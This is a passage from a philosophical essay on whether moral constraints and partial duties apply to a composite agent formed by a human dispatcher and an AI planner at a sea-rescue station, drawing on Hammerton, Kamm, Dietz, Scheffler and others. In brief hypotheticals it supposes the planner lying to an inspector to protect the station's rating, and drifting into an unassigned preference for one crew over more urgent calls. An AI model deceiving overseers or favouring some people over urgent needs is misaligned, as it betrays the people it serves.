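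So the composite would have the same rules as Ana, but those rules might not forbid the same acts. Frances Kamm, a leading defender of constraints, has argued that a constraint can't be agent-relative if it rests on the victim's inviolability rather than on something about the agent. In *Agent-Relativity and the Foundations of Moral Theory*, Hammerton (2017) replies that this confuses a rule's explanation with its logical form. The rule against killing still gives Ana and the planner different aims, even if facts about the people they might kill fully explain the rule. If that is right, facts about victims may explain why a composite has constraints, but what those constraints forbid depends on which acts are the composite's own.

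### The boat that isn't coming

At two in the morning a man in a leaking dinghy radios the station. The planner answers and tells him the boat will reach him in twenty minutes, so he stays where he is instead of trying to reach a sandbank. Five minutes earlier, the crew had phoned Ana to say the engine had failed and no boat was coming. She hasn't logged this yet, and she doesn't know the planner is talking to anyone.

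On the usual definition, a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive. Ana has made no statement, and the planner, if it believes anything, believes what it told the man, so neither of them lied. But if the two are a single speaker, that speaker seems to have told a man that a boat was coming while knowing it wasn't.

This conclusion requires that a composite believe whatever either of its members knows. We don't hold individuals to that standard. Suppose a woman knows that her son is travelling on the evening ferry, and heard at lunch that it was cancelled. If she fails to put the two facts together and tells her husband that the boy will be home by eight, she hasn't lied.

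Collins and Lawford-Smith's account of group agents also counts against pooling. On their view, members' beliefs are only inputs to the group's procedure, so what Ana knows about the engine is available to the composite but isn't yet its belief. If facts about the boat count only once somebody has logged them, the composite still believes at two o'clock that the boat is on its way, and it has made an honest mistake. It may have been careless, since a station shouldn't need five minutes to tell its own radio operator that the engine has failed. The composite could be at fault for that delay even if Ana was typing as fast as anyone could.

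A different procedure might give a different answer. Suppose the station's rule makes the on-duty coordinator's judgment about the boat's status the composite's judgment, just as the launch rule makes Ana's answer about reach the composite's answer. The composite then believes that no boat is coming as soon as Ana does. Whether it also told the man the opposite depends on what counts as a group's statement. Collins and Lawford-Smith explain group promises in two steps. First, the procedure commits the group to something and gives somebody the role of announcing it. That person then announces it, partly because of the group's decision and without otherwise going against her role.

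If we extend this to statements of fact, whether the composite made the statement depends on the planner's role. If the planner is supposed to tell callers what the composite believes, it went against its role, and its words were not the composite's statement. If it is supposed to read out the log, the composite made the statement but believed otherwise. Even that is not quite a lie, because no part of the procedure was meant to deceive the man. It is more like a slip of the tongue, as when someone giving directions says "left" but means "right".

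The composite looks much more like a liar if the gap between its members is there for a reason. Suppose a committee found years ago that callers panic when they hear doubt in the operator's voice. It therefore gave whoever answers the radio a screen that always shows a boat on its way, and gave the coordinator another that shows the boat's real position. The committee has since disbanded. Nobody told Ana what the radio operator's screen is for, and the planner can't see hers. The station uses the coordinator's screen to send out its boats, so that screen is the better guide to what the composite believes, and the composite uses the other to make callers believe something else. The arrangement as a whole includes a false statement, a contrary belief and an aim to deceive, though both of its present members are innocent.

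One could reply that the committee is the liar and the procedure is only its recorded message. That is plausible if every caller hears the same thing. It is less plausible if the procedure estimates how likely each caller is to panic and switches to the false screen only when the risk is high, because then the committee never decided to deceive this particular man.

The constraint against lying would work differently for the composite than for Ana. She complies by not saying what she believes to be false, and both she and the planner were already doing that at two in the morning. The composite could comply only by changing how information reaches the radio, for instance by giving both members the same screen. So a rule that forbids a person from saying something can require a composite to share information between its members.

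### One promise against five

The other difference concerns wrongs an agent could prevent by doing a wrong of its own. Suppose the station has one satellite link. Ana has promised to call a trawler skipper at six with the state of the harbour entrance, and the planner has promised the same to five yachts. The promises matter equally, and nobody's life depends on them. If Ana makes her call, the link will be busy and the planner will break all five of its promises. If she gives up the link, the planner will keep its promises but she will break hers.

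Hammerton describes a similar choice for an individual. Sylvia has promised to meet a friend to help with his tax return, and she has the last taxi in town. Two strangers need it to keep comparable promises at the other end of town. Sylvia would prevent two broken promises at the cost of one by giving up the taxi, but common sense seems to require her to keep her own. If x is Ana, her case is the same, and preventing five breaches by the planner does not entitle her to break her word.

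Now suppose the station lets both of them promise calls on its behalf, so that the composite made all six promises. If x is the composite, the five breaches are now its own too, so a rule against breaking one's word even to prevent breaches by others does not apply.

What the composite ought to do depends on the exact form of the constraint. Hammerton distinguishes four forms, all of which require Sylvia to keep her promise. Their requirements differ when one agent can't keep all the promises it has made. The table shows what each form would require for Ana's promise.

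| Constraint on x | Ana as x | Composite as x, all six calls due tonight | Composite as x, Ana's call due tonight and the others next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never break a promise | Keep it | Wrong either way | Wrong either way |
| Never break a promise when able to keep it | Keep it | No verdict | No verdict |
| Break as few promises as possible overall | Keep it | Break it | Break it |
| At each moment, break as few as possible at that moment | Keep it | Break it | Keep it |

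(The second row assumes that being able to keep a promise means being able to keep it along with the others.)

When all the calls are due at once, a flat ban on breaking promises gives the composite no guidance. Hammerton thinks this is a serious defect. In one of his examples, Carlo the anarchist is throwing a grenade into a crowd when he realises that it is wrong. He can't stop his arm, but he can flick his wrist so that the grenade kills either one person or two. It would be strange if morality gave him no guidance about which to choose.

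The two rules about breaking as few promises as possible do give advice. Hammerton worries that a deontologist who accepts them gives each agent a quantity to minimize, and so becomes a consequentialist about that agent's own conduct. Someone who agrees with Taurek that the numbers don't count could instead toss a coin between the trawler and the yachts, or hold a lottery in which the trawler has one chance in six. Hammerton replies that most people think it plainly better to break one promise than several.

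Individuals rarely face this predicament, since few people have to be in several conversations at once. A composite with a planner that can hold a hundred conversations might face it every day. Deontologists can treat Carlo's case as a curiosity, but they would need a settled answer for the composite.

The composite may also have gone wrong earlier than either member did. Hammerton points out that someone who must break as few promises as possible overall already does wrong when she makes promises she can't all keep. Ana could keep the one promise she made, and the planner could keep its five, but the composite made all six and couldn't keep them together. A shared diary would have prevented the conflict.

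### Does it matter when?

The last two rows of the table conflict if the planner's five calls are not due until next week. Suppose Ana's call to the trawler skipper tonight would use up the station's satellite allowance. If the composite ought to break as few promises as possible overall, it should break tonight's promise to the skipper, but if it ought to avoid breaking promises at each moment, it should keep that promise even though it will then have to break the five due next week.

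Philosophers have discussed a grimmer version of this puzzle, in which someone can kill one person to prevent herself from killing five others. Christa Johnson (2019), in *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology*, observes that the usual defence of constraints does not cover it. That defence appeals to her special concern with her own killings, which gives her no guidance if all six would be hers. Johnson rejects the view that she may violate the constraint to reduce her own total. She holds instead that constraints are relative to time as well as to the agent. We could write such a rule like this:

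> Every agent x ought, at every time t, to ensure that x does not kill at t.

The time of acting now appears twice in the rule, as the agent does, so the killings that x might commit next week are no reason for x to kill today. Under the corresponding rule about promises, Ana and the composite both ought to keep the promise tonight, Ana because the later breaches would be the planner's, and the composite because its other breaches would happen at a later time. If constraints are relative only to the agent, Ana ought to keep the promise and the composite ought to break it.

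Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, discusses a case of Judith Thomson's that supports the stricter view. A doctor has caused organ failure in five patients and can save them only by killing a healthy sixth person and using his organs. If he does nothing, he will have killed five people. Thomson concluded that he has no more right to kill the sixth than any other doctor has. If so, a composite could not justify a killing on the grounds that its own planner had put five people in danger. Ana certainly couldn't justify it that way, and redescribing the planner's five victims as the composite's would not make the killing permissible.

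Hammerton reports that deontologists tend to divide over such cases according to why they accept constraints. Those who appeal to the agent's integrity or clean hands often let an agent violate a constraint once to avoid violating it more often, while those who appeal to the victim's dignity usually do not, because the one who would suffer now has the same claim whoever threatens the five. The argument for applying constraints to groups relied on facts about victims, so anyone who accepts it has some reason to think that a composite may not harm one person to spare five, even if it would otherwise harm the five itself.

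The time-relative rule isn't enough on its own, though. If the composite cared only about promises due at this moment, it would have no reason to charge a battery tonight for next week's calls. Hammerton therefore adds the rule about breaking as few promises as possible overall, but applies it only where it doesn't conflict with the time-relative rule.

The objection to trading also seems to fail when the same person gains and loses. If the station owed the trawler skipper all six calls, it could reasonably give up tonight's to make the other five, and he would probably release Ana from her promise if she asked. Hammerton argues that a constraint on promise-breaking should allow for this by treating promises made to one person differently from promises made to several people.

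The composite must also last until next week for those breaches to be its own. Suppose the station plans to replace the planner on Sunday. According to Collins and Lawford-Smith, a group can persist either because its later beliefs and decisions derive from its earlier ones or because enough of its members stay. If the new planner inherits the log and the list of promised calls, the composite would pass the first test. It is less clear that it would pass the second, since it would lose half its members at once.

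If the composite doesn't survive, a successor commits next week's breaches, and even a purely agent-relative rule requires the present composite to keep tonight's promise. Whether the composite may let the trawler skipper down on Friday would then depend on a change of software on Sunday, which is hard to believe. The time-relative rule avoids this result because what it requires on Friday doesn't depend on whether the same agent breaks the promises next week.

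### Turning the boat

When one agent would kill all the victims, timing does not always settle what that agent may do. Kamm imagines a trolley driver who will run over five people unless he presses a button that topples a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. The driver would kill either way, and at the same moment. A rule to kill as few people as possible at each moment would require him to press the button. Kamm thinks that he may not press it, although he may turn the trolley onto a side track where it will kill one person. So even someone who will otherwise kill five people is limited in what he may do to kill fewer.

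The side track also raises a question about who x is. Philippa Foot argued that the driver may turn the trolley because he is choosing between killing five and killing one. Thomson then imagined a bystander at a switch, who would only be letting the five die if he did nothing. She first thought the bystander may turn the trolley too, but by 2008 she had changed her mind.

Suppose the planner is steering the station's boat by remote control when the throttle jams, with five swimmers ahead. The planner can no longer change course, but Ana has a separate control that would turn the boat towards a single swimmer. If x is Ana, she is in the bystander's position, and on Thomson's later view she must leave the control alone. If x is the composite, it is the driver, and on Foot's view it should turn the boat. The two views are compatible, since Thomson came to accept Foot's. Someone who holds both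 must therefore know whether Ana is acting alone or as part of the composite before telling her what to do.

Kamm defends Thomson's earlier view that a bystander may turn the trolley. On that view, Ana may turn the boat whether we treat her or the composite as the agent. The two cases might still differ, because Kamm allows that a driver may have a duty to kill the smaller number where a bystander only has permission. Neither Ana nor the composite may stop the boat by knocking a man off the pier into its path.

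### A constraint that everyone shares

The bearer would matter less if constraints gave everybody the same aim. Dougherty (2011), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, thinks they could. In his example, the mafia will kill two strangers unless you kill a third. Dougherty suggests replacing the usual agent-relative constraint with a rule that every agent ought to ensure that nobody kills to prevent more killings by others. This rule doesn't refer back to the agent it addresses, so you, the mafia and a passer-by all have the same aim, and it still forbids you to kill the third stranger.

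Dougherty has two reasons for preferring it. An agent-relative rule can look like a concern with keeping one's own hands clean, which is a poor reason for letting an extra person die. Such a rule also doesn't require a bystander to object, whereas Dougherty thinks a bystander who could stop you from killing the third stranger ought to do so. A blog post that supports his view, *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* (2021), describes a deontologist of the usual kind watching someone hesitate on the footbridge and shouting "Push!" Bruns (2021) also defends traditional deontology as an agent-neutral theory that gives priority to people's moral standing.

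The shared rule for promises would be that nobody should break one promise to prevent others from breaking more. Ana, the planner, the composite and the coordinator at the next station would all have this aim, and we wouldn't have to decide which of them is x.

We would still have to count agents, however, because of the word "others". If Ana gives up the satellite link, she breaks one promise to prevent five breaches by the planner, which the rule forbids. If the composite is the only agent, it breaks one promise to prevent five breaches of its own, and the rule doesn't apply. As long as Ana remains an agent in her own right, the composite can follow the rule by making sure that *she* does not break her promise to prevent the planner's breaches. The two verdicts then agree because we have counted Ana and the planner separately, so it still matters who did what.

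Hammerton (2017), in *Is Agent-Neutral Deontology Possible?*, doubts that Dougherty's rule can be both agent-neutral and a constraint. He asks what "ensure" means when Tom and Mary are each about to kill one person to prevent more killings by others, and you can stop them both only by killing one person yourself. If you must guarantee that nobody kills to prevent more killings, you can't follow the rule. If you must guarantee this only when you can, you get no guidance from it here. If you must minimize such killings, you have to commit one, which is what a constraint should forbid. And if your first priority must be not to commit one yourself, the rule is agent-relative again.

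Hammerton then considers a repair adapted from a suggestion of Dougherty's. Everyone should prefer the outcome without the "upstream" killing, the one whose absence would help to explain why the other killings happen. This forbids you to kill in order to stop Tom and Mary, and it gives everyone the same aim. In Hammerton's counterexample, you and Ethel both want Joe dead, and you know that you are too weak-willed to resist killing him if you get the chance. Tonight you must leave the keys to a shared car in one of two places. In one, Ethel will find them and drive off to kill Joe, and in the other, you will. Neither killing is upstream of the other, so the repaired rule does not favor either place, whereas Hammerton thinks any deontologist must say you should make sure you are not the killer.

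The example is less decisive than his argument about Tom and Mary. In *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*, Emet (2010) finds it odd to regard a murder as a worse outcome because he would be the one committing it. He thinks constraints are plausible only if they reflect something about the victim, such as the respect we owe him, rather than the agent's moral cleanliness. On that view, you certainly may not kill Joe tomorrow, but it is much less clear that you owe it to Joe to arrange tonight for Ethel to kill him instead.

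But suppose Hammerton is right about the keys. An inspector will ring the station about a late launch, and either Ana or the planner can take the call. Ana knows that she would lie to protect a friend on the crew, and she knows from its past calls that the planner would lie to protect the station's rating. If x is Ana, she should leave the call to the planner so that she isn't the one who lies. If x is the composite, it will lie whoever answers, so it has no such reason to prefer one member to the other.

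## To whom would a composite owe special concern?

A constraint against lying protects anyone who might hear the lie, so a composite could be subject to it without having ties to anybody. Partiality, however, requires a relationship. Ana has a reason to give extra weight to the man on the raft because he is her brother. A composite could have such a reason only if it had relationships of its own or could somehow share in hers.

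### The prime minister's child

David Copp suggests that the prime minister in his hostage case has a moral obligation to give in to the outlaws who hold her child, although the government as a whole has a moral obligation to refuse. Botting (2011), in *The weak collective agential autonomy thesis*, defends Copp using a version in which a gunman will kill the prime minister herself unless she releases a dangerous prisoner. Only she has the authority to release him, and if she does, the government has released him. Her obligation to keep him locked up conflicts with a stronger obligation to preserve her own life. The government also has an obligation to keep him locked up, but its life is not at stake, so nothing outweighs that obligation.

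Seumas Miller objects that we should separate what she owes as prime minister from what she owes as an individual. As prime minister she ought, all things considered, to refuse, and because she acts in the government's name, the government ought to refuse too. If she gives in, we can excuse her only as an individual. Botting doubts that an obligation can hold both "all things considered" and "as prime minister", since considering her only as prime minister leaves some things out. He quotes Copp's remark that once we have taken people's roles into account, we still have to ask what they themselves ought to do. This seems right, because the prime minister has only one decision to make, and her office and her child both bear on it.

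Miller also argues that the government can't be responsible for the release, since nobody else in it knew what was happening or could have stopped it. Botting replies that this assumes a group is responsible only if its members are, which Copp denies.

Kirk Ludwig thinks the prime minister ought to refuse, just as her government ought to, because anyone who freely takes that office accepts that public duties override private ones. Botting answers that whether an office has this effect depends on the institution and on what its rules accept as a justification. A hospital, for example, may forbid a surgeon to move her husband up a waiting list but not expect her to stay at work while he is dying.

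Another of Ludwig's objections is more awkward for composites. Copp describes a prison board that rejects better security measures shortly before a riot. Three of its four members vote against the measures, each for a good private reason, and Copp blames the board but not the members. Ludwig asks us to imagine that one of the three, Ted, is the whole board. Ted's excuse is as good as before, yet it would be strange to blame the board but not Ted. Botting insists that even then Ted can have reasons that the board lacks.

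Ana is the only person in the composite, so her case looks rather like Ted's. If she alone decides where the boat goes, calling her "the dispatch desk" does not add a second verdict about where it ought to go. But suppose the station has adopted a procedure that can send the boat somewhere she would not have sent it. Then a second verdict could apply to something besides Ana, and Copp's question arises again.

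### Two strangers and a child

The arguments about public office do not arise in Dietz's case Rescue Mission. Dietz thinks that the rescuer in this case ought to save her own child, although she and her partner, as a pair, ought to save two strangers. "Ought" here refers to what the rescuer or the pair has most reason to do, all things considered, and not just to moral obligation. Her help would certainly matter, since the strangers will die without it and the rescue will succeed with it. Dietz grants that belonging to the pair may give her some reason to do her part, but thinks her reason to save her child is stronger.

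Believing that all reasons are agent-neutral avoids this conflict, and Dietz allows that this slightly strengthens the case for that belief. But most people find it obvious that parents have special reasons to save their own children, and it is hard to see why joining a rescue party would always outweigh those reasons. One could also deny that groups have reasons, but that would make it harder to explain, for instance, the thought that humanity as a whole ought to act on climate change.

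A more moderate reply is that the group inherits its members' reasons. If the child is special to one rescuer, perhaps the pair has a special reason to save the child, or at least to let that rescuer go to her. Dietz answers by changing the case so that the other two people in danger are the second rescuer's children. The pair would then inherit parental reasons from both members, and two children presumably outweigh one. So the pair ought to save the two, but the first rescuer still ought to save her own child.

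Another proposal is that a group should disregard any plan that would require a member to act against her own decisive reasons. Dietz objects that the pair would then have no reason to save the strangers, or none that it should take into account. Suppose the pair could also spend the day playing checkers. They clearly ought to save the strangers instead, and there is nothing wrong with playing checkers, so they must have some reason to save the strangers. He concedes that one could avoid this objection by holding the controversial view that reasons only ever favour one option over another. There might then be a reason to save the strangers rather than play checkers, but no reason simply to save them.

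The checkers argument shows that the pair has a reason to save the strangers, but not that this reason outweighs any reason it has to save the child instead. To show that, Dietz assumes that the child has no special importance for the pair.

Gunnar Björnsson offers a case that suggests the opposite. Each of three parents can either save her own child or join a risky attempt to save more children, including hers. Björnsson finds it intuitive that if no parent is morally obliged to take the risk, the three together are not obliged to take it either. Dietz can accept this, because he is discussing reasons rather than obligations. He adds that anyone who thinks loosely organised groups get their reasons only from their members can imagine that the pair in Rescue Mission has roles and a decision procedure.

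Stephanie Collins holds that a group has no obligation to do something if a member is not morally permitted to do her part. On this view, the pair in Rescue Mission would have no obligation to save the strangers if the mother may not abandon her child. But Dietz points out that the pair might still have to save them if taking part would cost the rescuer her own life instead, because she would be morally permitted to sacrifice herself even though she would have a strong reason to refuse. He argues that in such conflicts the group and the member cannot both be fully rational.

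### How much does Ana's brother count?

To apply this to the dispatch case, suppose each life has a weight of 1 but Ana gives her brother a weight of 5. Saving him then counts for 5 and saving the strangers for 2, so she ought to save him.

Let t be the share of her extra weight that passes up to the composite. Her extra weight is 4, so for the composite her brother counts as:

> 1 + 4t

If t is 0, he counts the same as anyone else, as the child does for Dietz's pair. If t is 1, he counts as 5, and the composite agrees with Ana. The composite favours the strangers when 1 + 4t is less than 2, which means when t is below 0.25. At exactly 0.25, it favours neither place.

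More generally, if Ana gives her brother a weight of w and there are n strangers, the composite favours the strangers when t is below (n − 1)/(w − 1). The table gives this limit for some other values of w and n.

| Weight Ana gives her brother | Two strangers | Three strangers | Four strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 101 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

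Nobody could measure these weights, but the more Ana's brother counts for her, the smaller the share that would change the composite's verdict. Dietz thinks that a parent may have more reason to save her child than to save even a large number of strangers. If her child has a weight of 101, the pair ought to save the two strangers only if less than a hundredth of the extra weight passes up to the pair. So his verdict requires groups to be almost completely impartial, not just less partial than their members.

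Dietz's reply about the other rescuer's children is also less effective against a composite. If both parents give their own children a weight of 5, the one child counts as 1 + 4t for the pair and the two children count as 2 + 8t. The second figure is always twice the first, so the conflict remains whatever t is. But the planner has no relatives in the water, so if t is above 0.25, the composite agrees with Ana that the boat should go to her brother, and the conflict disappears. Bringing it back in Dietz's way would require a second person at the desk who was the father of the two people Ana thought of as strangers. Letting reasons pass up therefore works better for a composite with one human member than for two human rescuers, provided that something justifies a high enough t.

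### What could fix the share?

The simplest proposal is to count each member equally, so the composite's weight for Ana's brother is the average of its members' weights. Ana's weight is 5 and the planner's is 1, so the average is 3. Then t is 0.5, and the boat should go to the brother. But suppose the planner consists of separate programs for drift, weather and fuel. If each is a member, the average falls to 2 and the two places tie. With a fourth program for the radio, it falls to 1.8 and the boat should go to the strangers. The way an engineer divided up the software can't determine which of these people the composite ought to save.

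We could instead set t by how much Ana contributes to the decision. Ludwig similarly proposes dividing responsibility among a group's members in proportion to what each contributed. This avoids counting programs, but how much Ana's brother counts would then depend on the weather. On a clear night, when the planner has good data, Ana might contribute 20% of the decision, and her brother would count as 1.8. In fog she might contribute 60%, and he would count as 3.4. Fog changes her share of the decision, but it doesn't bring the composite any closer to her brother.

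Perhaps the station's procedure fixes t. For Collins and Lawford-Smith, a group's procedure determines which aims count as the group's own, so the station could set t at 0 by telling the desk to ignore family ties, or raise it by letting a coordinator plead for a relative. But the procedure is a better guide to what the composite will do than to what it ought to do. A father who resolves to treat his son as a stranger still owes him a father's care. Likewise, if the composite owed Ana's brother special concern, the station could not abolish that duty by amending its rules. A rule in his favour would look like nepotism if the composite owed him no such concern.

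A share above zero therefore needs some relationship to justify it. Two parents searching for their missing son have a special reason, as a pair, to find him. He is the son of both, and that is why they are searching together, so we don't need to explain the pair's reason as a fraction of the mother's. Ana's brother, by contrast, is related to only one member of the composite, and the composite's purpose is to rescue whoever needs it.

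### Loyalties that somebody assigned

The planner has so far given every life a weight of 1, but its supplier could set it to give the company's own customers a weight of 3. If one of the two strangers is a customer, and this preference passes up at the same rate as Ana's, the customer counts as 1 + 2t for the composite and the strangers together count as 2 + 2t. The strangers then outweigh Ana's brother until t reaches 0.5, twice the previous limit. Yet it would be absurd if a commercial setting gave the composite a moral reason to prefer the customer. So if any partiality passes up, not every preference that a member happens to have can do so.

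*Two approaches to stakeholder identification* (2004), an essay on business ethics, suggests a way to separate the two cases. On what it calls the relationship approach, a company has special duties to particular groups because of its relationships with them. On the assignment approach, we distribute responsibilities by pragmatic rules derived from general moral considerations. A company might owe its staff special concern on either view, but for different reasons.

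A planner can easily have assigned responsibilities. A coastguard might give each of its planners a stretch of coast, so that somebody answers every call. Each planner would then attend first to the people on its own stretch, but this division would serve the agent-neutral purpose of saving as many people as possible. If the coastguard redrew the boundaries, a planner should look after the people on its new stretch instead. Ana's tie to her brother is different because it does not exist to make rescues efficient, and nobody could reassign it to someone else.

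It is harder to say what would make a partiality the planner's own. A built-in partiality could still qualify, since people do not choose to love their parents either. Suppose that after four years of working with one trawler crew, the planner starts to put their calls ahead of more urgent ones, although nobody has told it to. The crew may simply give unusually clear positions, and the planner may have learned that it succeeds more often when it helps them. In that case it would switch to any other crew who gave clearer ones, whereas people do not usually replace a friend with a stranger who speaks more clearly.

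If the planner stayed loyal to the crew after their radio broke and their reports became useless, we could reasonably call this attachment, at least for the purpose of predicting its behaviour. We would still have to ask whether it had good reason to be attached to them. Whatever the answer, the people with more urgent calls would have a strong complaint.

Assigned loyalties can also be real duties. A solicitor has to put her client's interests first because he is her client, even if her firm could just as easily have assigned her another. But she accepted that role when she took the case. In his lecture *Families, Nations, and Strangers*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler separates duties created by contracts and agreements from those people owe their families and friends. Ana's duty to her brother is a family duty and did not arise from an agreement.

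### Relationships valued for themselves

In *Families, Nations, and Strangers*, Scheffler (1995) calls the duties that come with close relationships and membership of significant groups "associative duties". People have claimed to owe them to relatives and friends, but also to neighbours, coworkers, compatriots and members of the same union, team or gang. These relationships have no obvious feature in common. People choose some and are born into others, and two members of the same nation may never meet. Scheffler's explanation is that almost any group or relationship can seem to create such duties if it matters to the people in it. Those who disapprove of gangs may then deny that gang members owe each other anything.

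Associative duties can affect whom one may harm as well as whom one should help. In Scheffler's example, a runaway trolley reaches a fork, with the driver's brother trapped on one branch and a stranger on the other. Many people would think the driver ought to steer towards the stranger. So if a composite did have a brother, this might affect which way it steered a boat with a jammed throttle, as well as where it sent a boat to help.

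Some philosophers object that nobody can have special duties without doing something to take them on. On this voluntarist view, a composite could acquire special duties fairly easily, because it could accept them through its procedure. But these duties would resemble promises, and the composite has promised Ana's brother nothing. Collins and Lawford-Smith mention another view, on which we owe special concern to people especially vulnerable to what we do. That fits a rescue station well, but with one boat at sea the two strangers are as vulnerable to its decision as the brother.

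Collins and Lawford-Smith develop a view from a later article of Scheffler's, that people have special responsibilities to those with whom they have a relationship they have reason to value for itself, and not merely as a means. A man who visits his uncle only because he hopes to inherit the house values the relationship as a means, though he may have reason to value it for itself. Abizadeh and Gilabert (2008), in *Is There a Genuine Tension Between Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism and Special Responsibilities?*, add that no relationship is valuable unconditionally. A coastguard officer might have a long and warm friendship with a smuggler and still not owe the smuggler a warning about the next patrol.

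Collins and Lawford-Smith argue that groups can meet Scheffler's condition. Their example is Australia and New Zealand, which share a colonial history, fought together in two world wars and are each home to many of the other's citizens. People think that each country owes the other help after a natural disaster, even without a promise and even if the United States could help more easily. By contrast, two competing banks have a relationship only for what each can get out of it, and it is hard to believe that either owes the other special concern.

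A dispatch desk could have relationships of both sorts. It might value a fuel supplier only for cheap diesel, but have covered for a neighbouring station for thirty years whenever that station's boat was under repair. We can adapt the point about the United States into a test. Suppose the neighbour's boat breaks down and a naval vessel could take over its calls more easily than the desk could. If the desk still owes the neighbour some help, efficiency doesn't fully explain why. Part of the reason may be what the two stations have done for each other.

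None of this makes the man on the raft the desk's brother. He may never have dealt with the desk, and it has no shared past with him to value. Ana grew up with him, but she can value their relationship for itself without giving everyone she works with a reason to value it too.

### What the composite owes Ana

A composite could have a relationship with Ana, which would connect it less directly to her brother. Collins and Lawford-Smith argue that belonging to a club, nation or church may be valuable in itself. A club might then owe its members more concern than it owes outsiders. An individual has no such duties to her own parts, such as her hand or liver, because they are not agents. But Collins and Lawford-Smith do not treat a club's duty to its members as a further kind of duty, because it still comes from a valuable relationship between agents, even though one is part of the other. By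 the same reasoning, the composite could owe special concern to the planner only if the planner were an agent too.

If Ana herself were adrift on her day off, the composite might have a special reason to save her because she is one of its members. This reason would be the composite's own, so we wouldn't need to ask how much of someone else's reason it had inherited. Her brother might have a stronger special reason to save her, and a stranger on the quay would have neither of these special reasons.

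When Ana's brother is the one adrift, a duty to her gives the composite a reason to care about how his death would affect her. That could justify setting t above zero, but the duty would be to her, not to him. An employer who owes its staff special concern might give a woman leave to nurse her sick father without having a duty to nurse him itself. Similarly, the composite might have a reason to let Ana go and look for her brother if a dinghy and someone to replace her were available. This is the weaker version of the idea that reasons pass up, on which the group ought to make room for a member to act on her own reasons.

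The two duties can also diverge. If Ana had quarrelled with her brother years ago and would hardly miss him, she might still have a duty as his sister to rescue him, but the composite would have much less reason to give him extra weight on her account. If, however, she were inconsolable at the prospect of losing a friend's dog, the composite would have some reason to consider that, though far from enough to outweigh two people's lives.

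### One night or thirty years

These possibilities assume that the composite lasts long enough to have relationships. One that Ana and the planner form for a single night seems too brief for that. Collins and Lawford-Smith explain the tie between Australia and New Zealand by the value of their past, present and expected future dealings, and a one-night composite has very little of any of these.

Length can't be a strict requirement, though. A mother has a special duty to a baby who is ten minutes old, and two strangers who survive a night in a lifeboat may reasonably feel that they owe each other something. But the mother can expect decades with her child, and each survivor can later value what they went through together. After the one-night composite dissolves, only Ana could value its relationships, and she would be valuing relationships of her own.

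Scheffler's examples suggest another way for a short-lived composite to qualify. Collins and Lawford-Smith report his view that members of the same fan club can have duties to each other even if neither knows the other exists. Groups can also belong to larger groups, so a composite formed this evening might immediately owe something to other rescue services, if belonging to that community is valuable in itself. That would explain why the composite should help another service keep up the traditions of sea rescue, but it would not give the composite a closer tie to one person in the water than to another.

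A composite with a permanent post at the station can have a history, including thirty years of favours to the neighbouring station, though it would still have no brother on the raft. That history belongs to the dispatch desk, whoever its members are at the time. Ana may therefore join a composite on her first evening that already owes the neighbouring station help, though she has never spoken to anyone who works there.

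## What should the person do when their own reasons and the composite's conflict?

Suppose the station's procedure gives Ana's brother no extra weight, and it picks the two strangers. The crew can reach them only by crossing a reef, and only Ana can guide the crew across it by radio. She could instead use the radio to send the boat to her brother. If a composite can have reasons of its own, it may be that the composite ought to save the strangers while Ana ought to save her brother.

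Dietz argues that a group and its member cannot both be fully rational in such a case. Applied to Ana, his argument has five steps:

1. A rational agent intends to do what it believes it ought to do, all things considered. This is true of groups as well as individuals.
2. Ana believes that she ought to save her brother. If she is rational, she intends to send the boat to him.
3. The composite believes that it ought to save the strangers. If it is rational, it intends to save them.
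4. A group intends to do something only if every member whose part is necessary intends to do that part. So if the composite intends to save the strangers, Ana intends to talk the crew across the reef.
5. Ana would then have two intentions that she knows she can't both carry out, which is irrational.

Either Ana or the composite could be rational alone. If Ana gives up the intention to help the strangers, the composite no longer intends what it believes it ought to do. "Ought" here means what each has most reason to do. Dietz allows that someone might rationally break a moral obligation if she had better reason to do something else.

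The fourth step is the easiest to doubt. A bakery seems able to intend to deliver bread on Tuesday even if its only driver has secretly decided to resign on Monday. Dietz discusses a similar example, a country that plans a war although many of its citizens won't fight, and replies that no single one of them is necessary. The driver is necessary, but the bakery doesn't know his decision, and Dietz assumes everyone knows the facts. Once the bakery learns nobody will drive the van, it can hope to deliver but can hardly intend to. Likewise, the composite might go on intending to save the strangers until Ana's decision reached the log.

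The conflict also disappears if everyone knows that Ana's part is unnecessary. For example, if a recording could guide the crew across the reef, the composite could intend the rescue regardless of what she intended.

### Nobody to do the weighing

Dietz thinks such a conflict would feel paralysing to a well-meaning member. Ana would start to help the strangers whenever she and the planner considered what they ought to do, then turn back to her brother whenever she considered what she herself ought to do. He contrasts this with Antigone, who perhaps ought to bury her brother, and Creon, who perhaps ought to stop her. They can't both succeed, but neither has to form conflicting intentions, whereas Ana does because she is part of the composite whose reasons conflict with hers.

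Dietz denies that Ana and the composite can settle their conflict the way people usually settle a dilemma, by weighing the reasons on each side. A woman who has promised to babysit on the night of a concert can weigh the promise against the pleasure of going because both reasons are hers. But the conclusion that Ana should save her brother already takes into account all of her reasons, including any reason to do her part in the rescue, and the conclusion that the composite should save the strangers already takes into account all of its reasons. Weighing the two conclusions would require a third agent that had both sets of reasons, and it is hard to say what that agent would be.

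But Ana doesn't need a third agent to find out what *she* should do. On Dietz's own view, she should save her brother. She may feel torn afterwards, as people often do even when they have chosen correctly. Still, nobody can judge from a standpoint outside both Ana and the composite which of them should give way.

### How much of the composite's reason is hers?

Ana's answer still depends on how far the composite's reasons count among her own. The simplest view is that if a group ought to do something, each member ought to do her part. In *What We Together Ought to Do*, Dietz rejects this view. If two people ought to paint a house together and one of them walks off, the other has no reason to stand there mixing paint. Doing one's part alone can also be disastrous, as when a million lives depend on what two people do:

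| | You do A | You do B |
|---|---|---|
| I do A | 100 saved | All die |
| I do B | All die | All saved |

Even if you and I together ought to do B, I had better do A if you are going to do A whatever happens. Christopher Woodard suggests that I might still have some reason to do my part in B. Dietz objects that if the group's reason had a strength of 1,000,000 and mine were even a thousandth as strong, mine would have a strength of 1,000 and outweigh my reason to save a hundred people.

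He proposes instead that a member inherits a group's reason only if the group will act on it once she does her part. Even then, she inherits only a reason, which other reasons can outweigh. Frank Jackson's stronger principle, that she then *ought* to do her part, would require the mother in Rescue Mission to let her child die.

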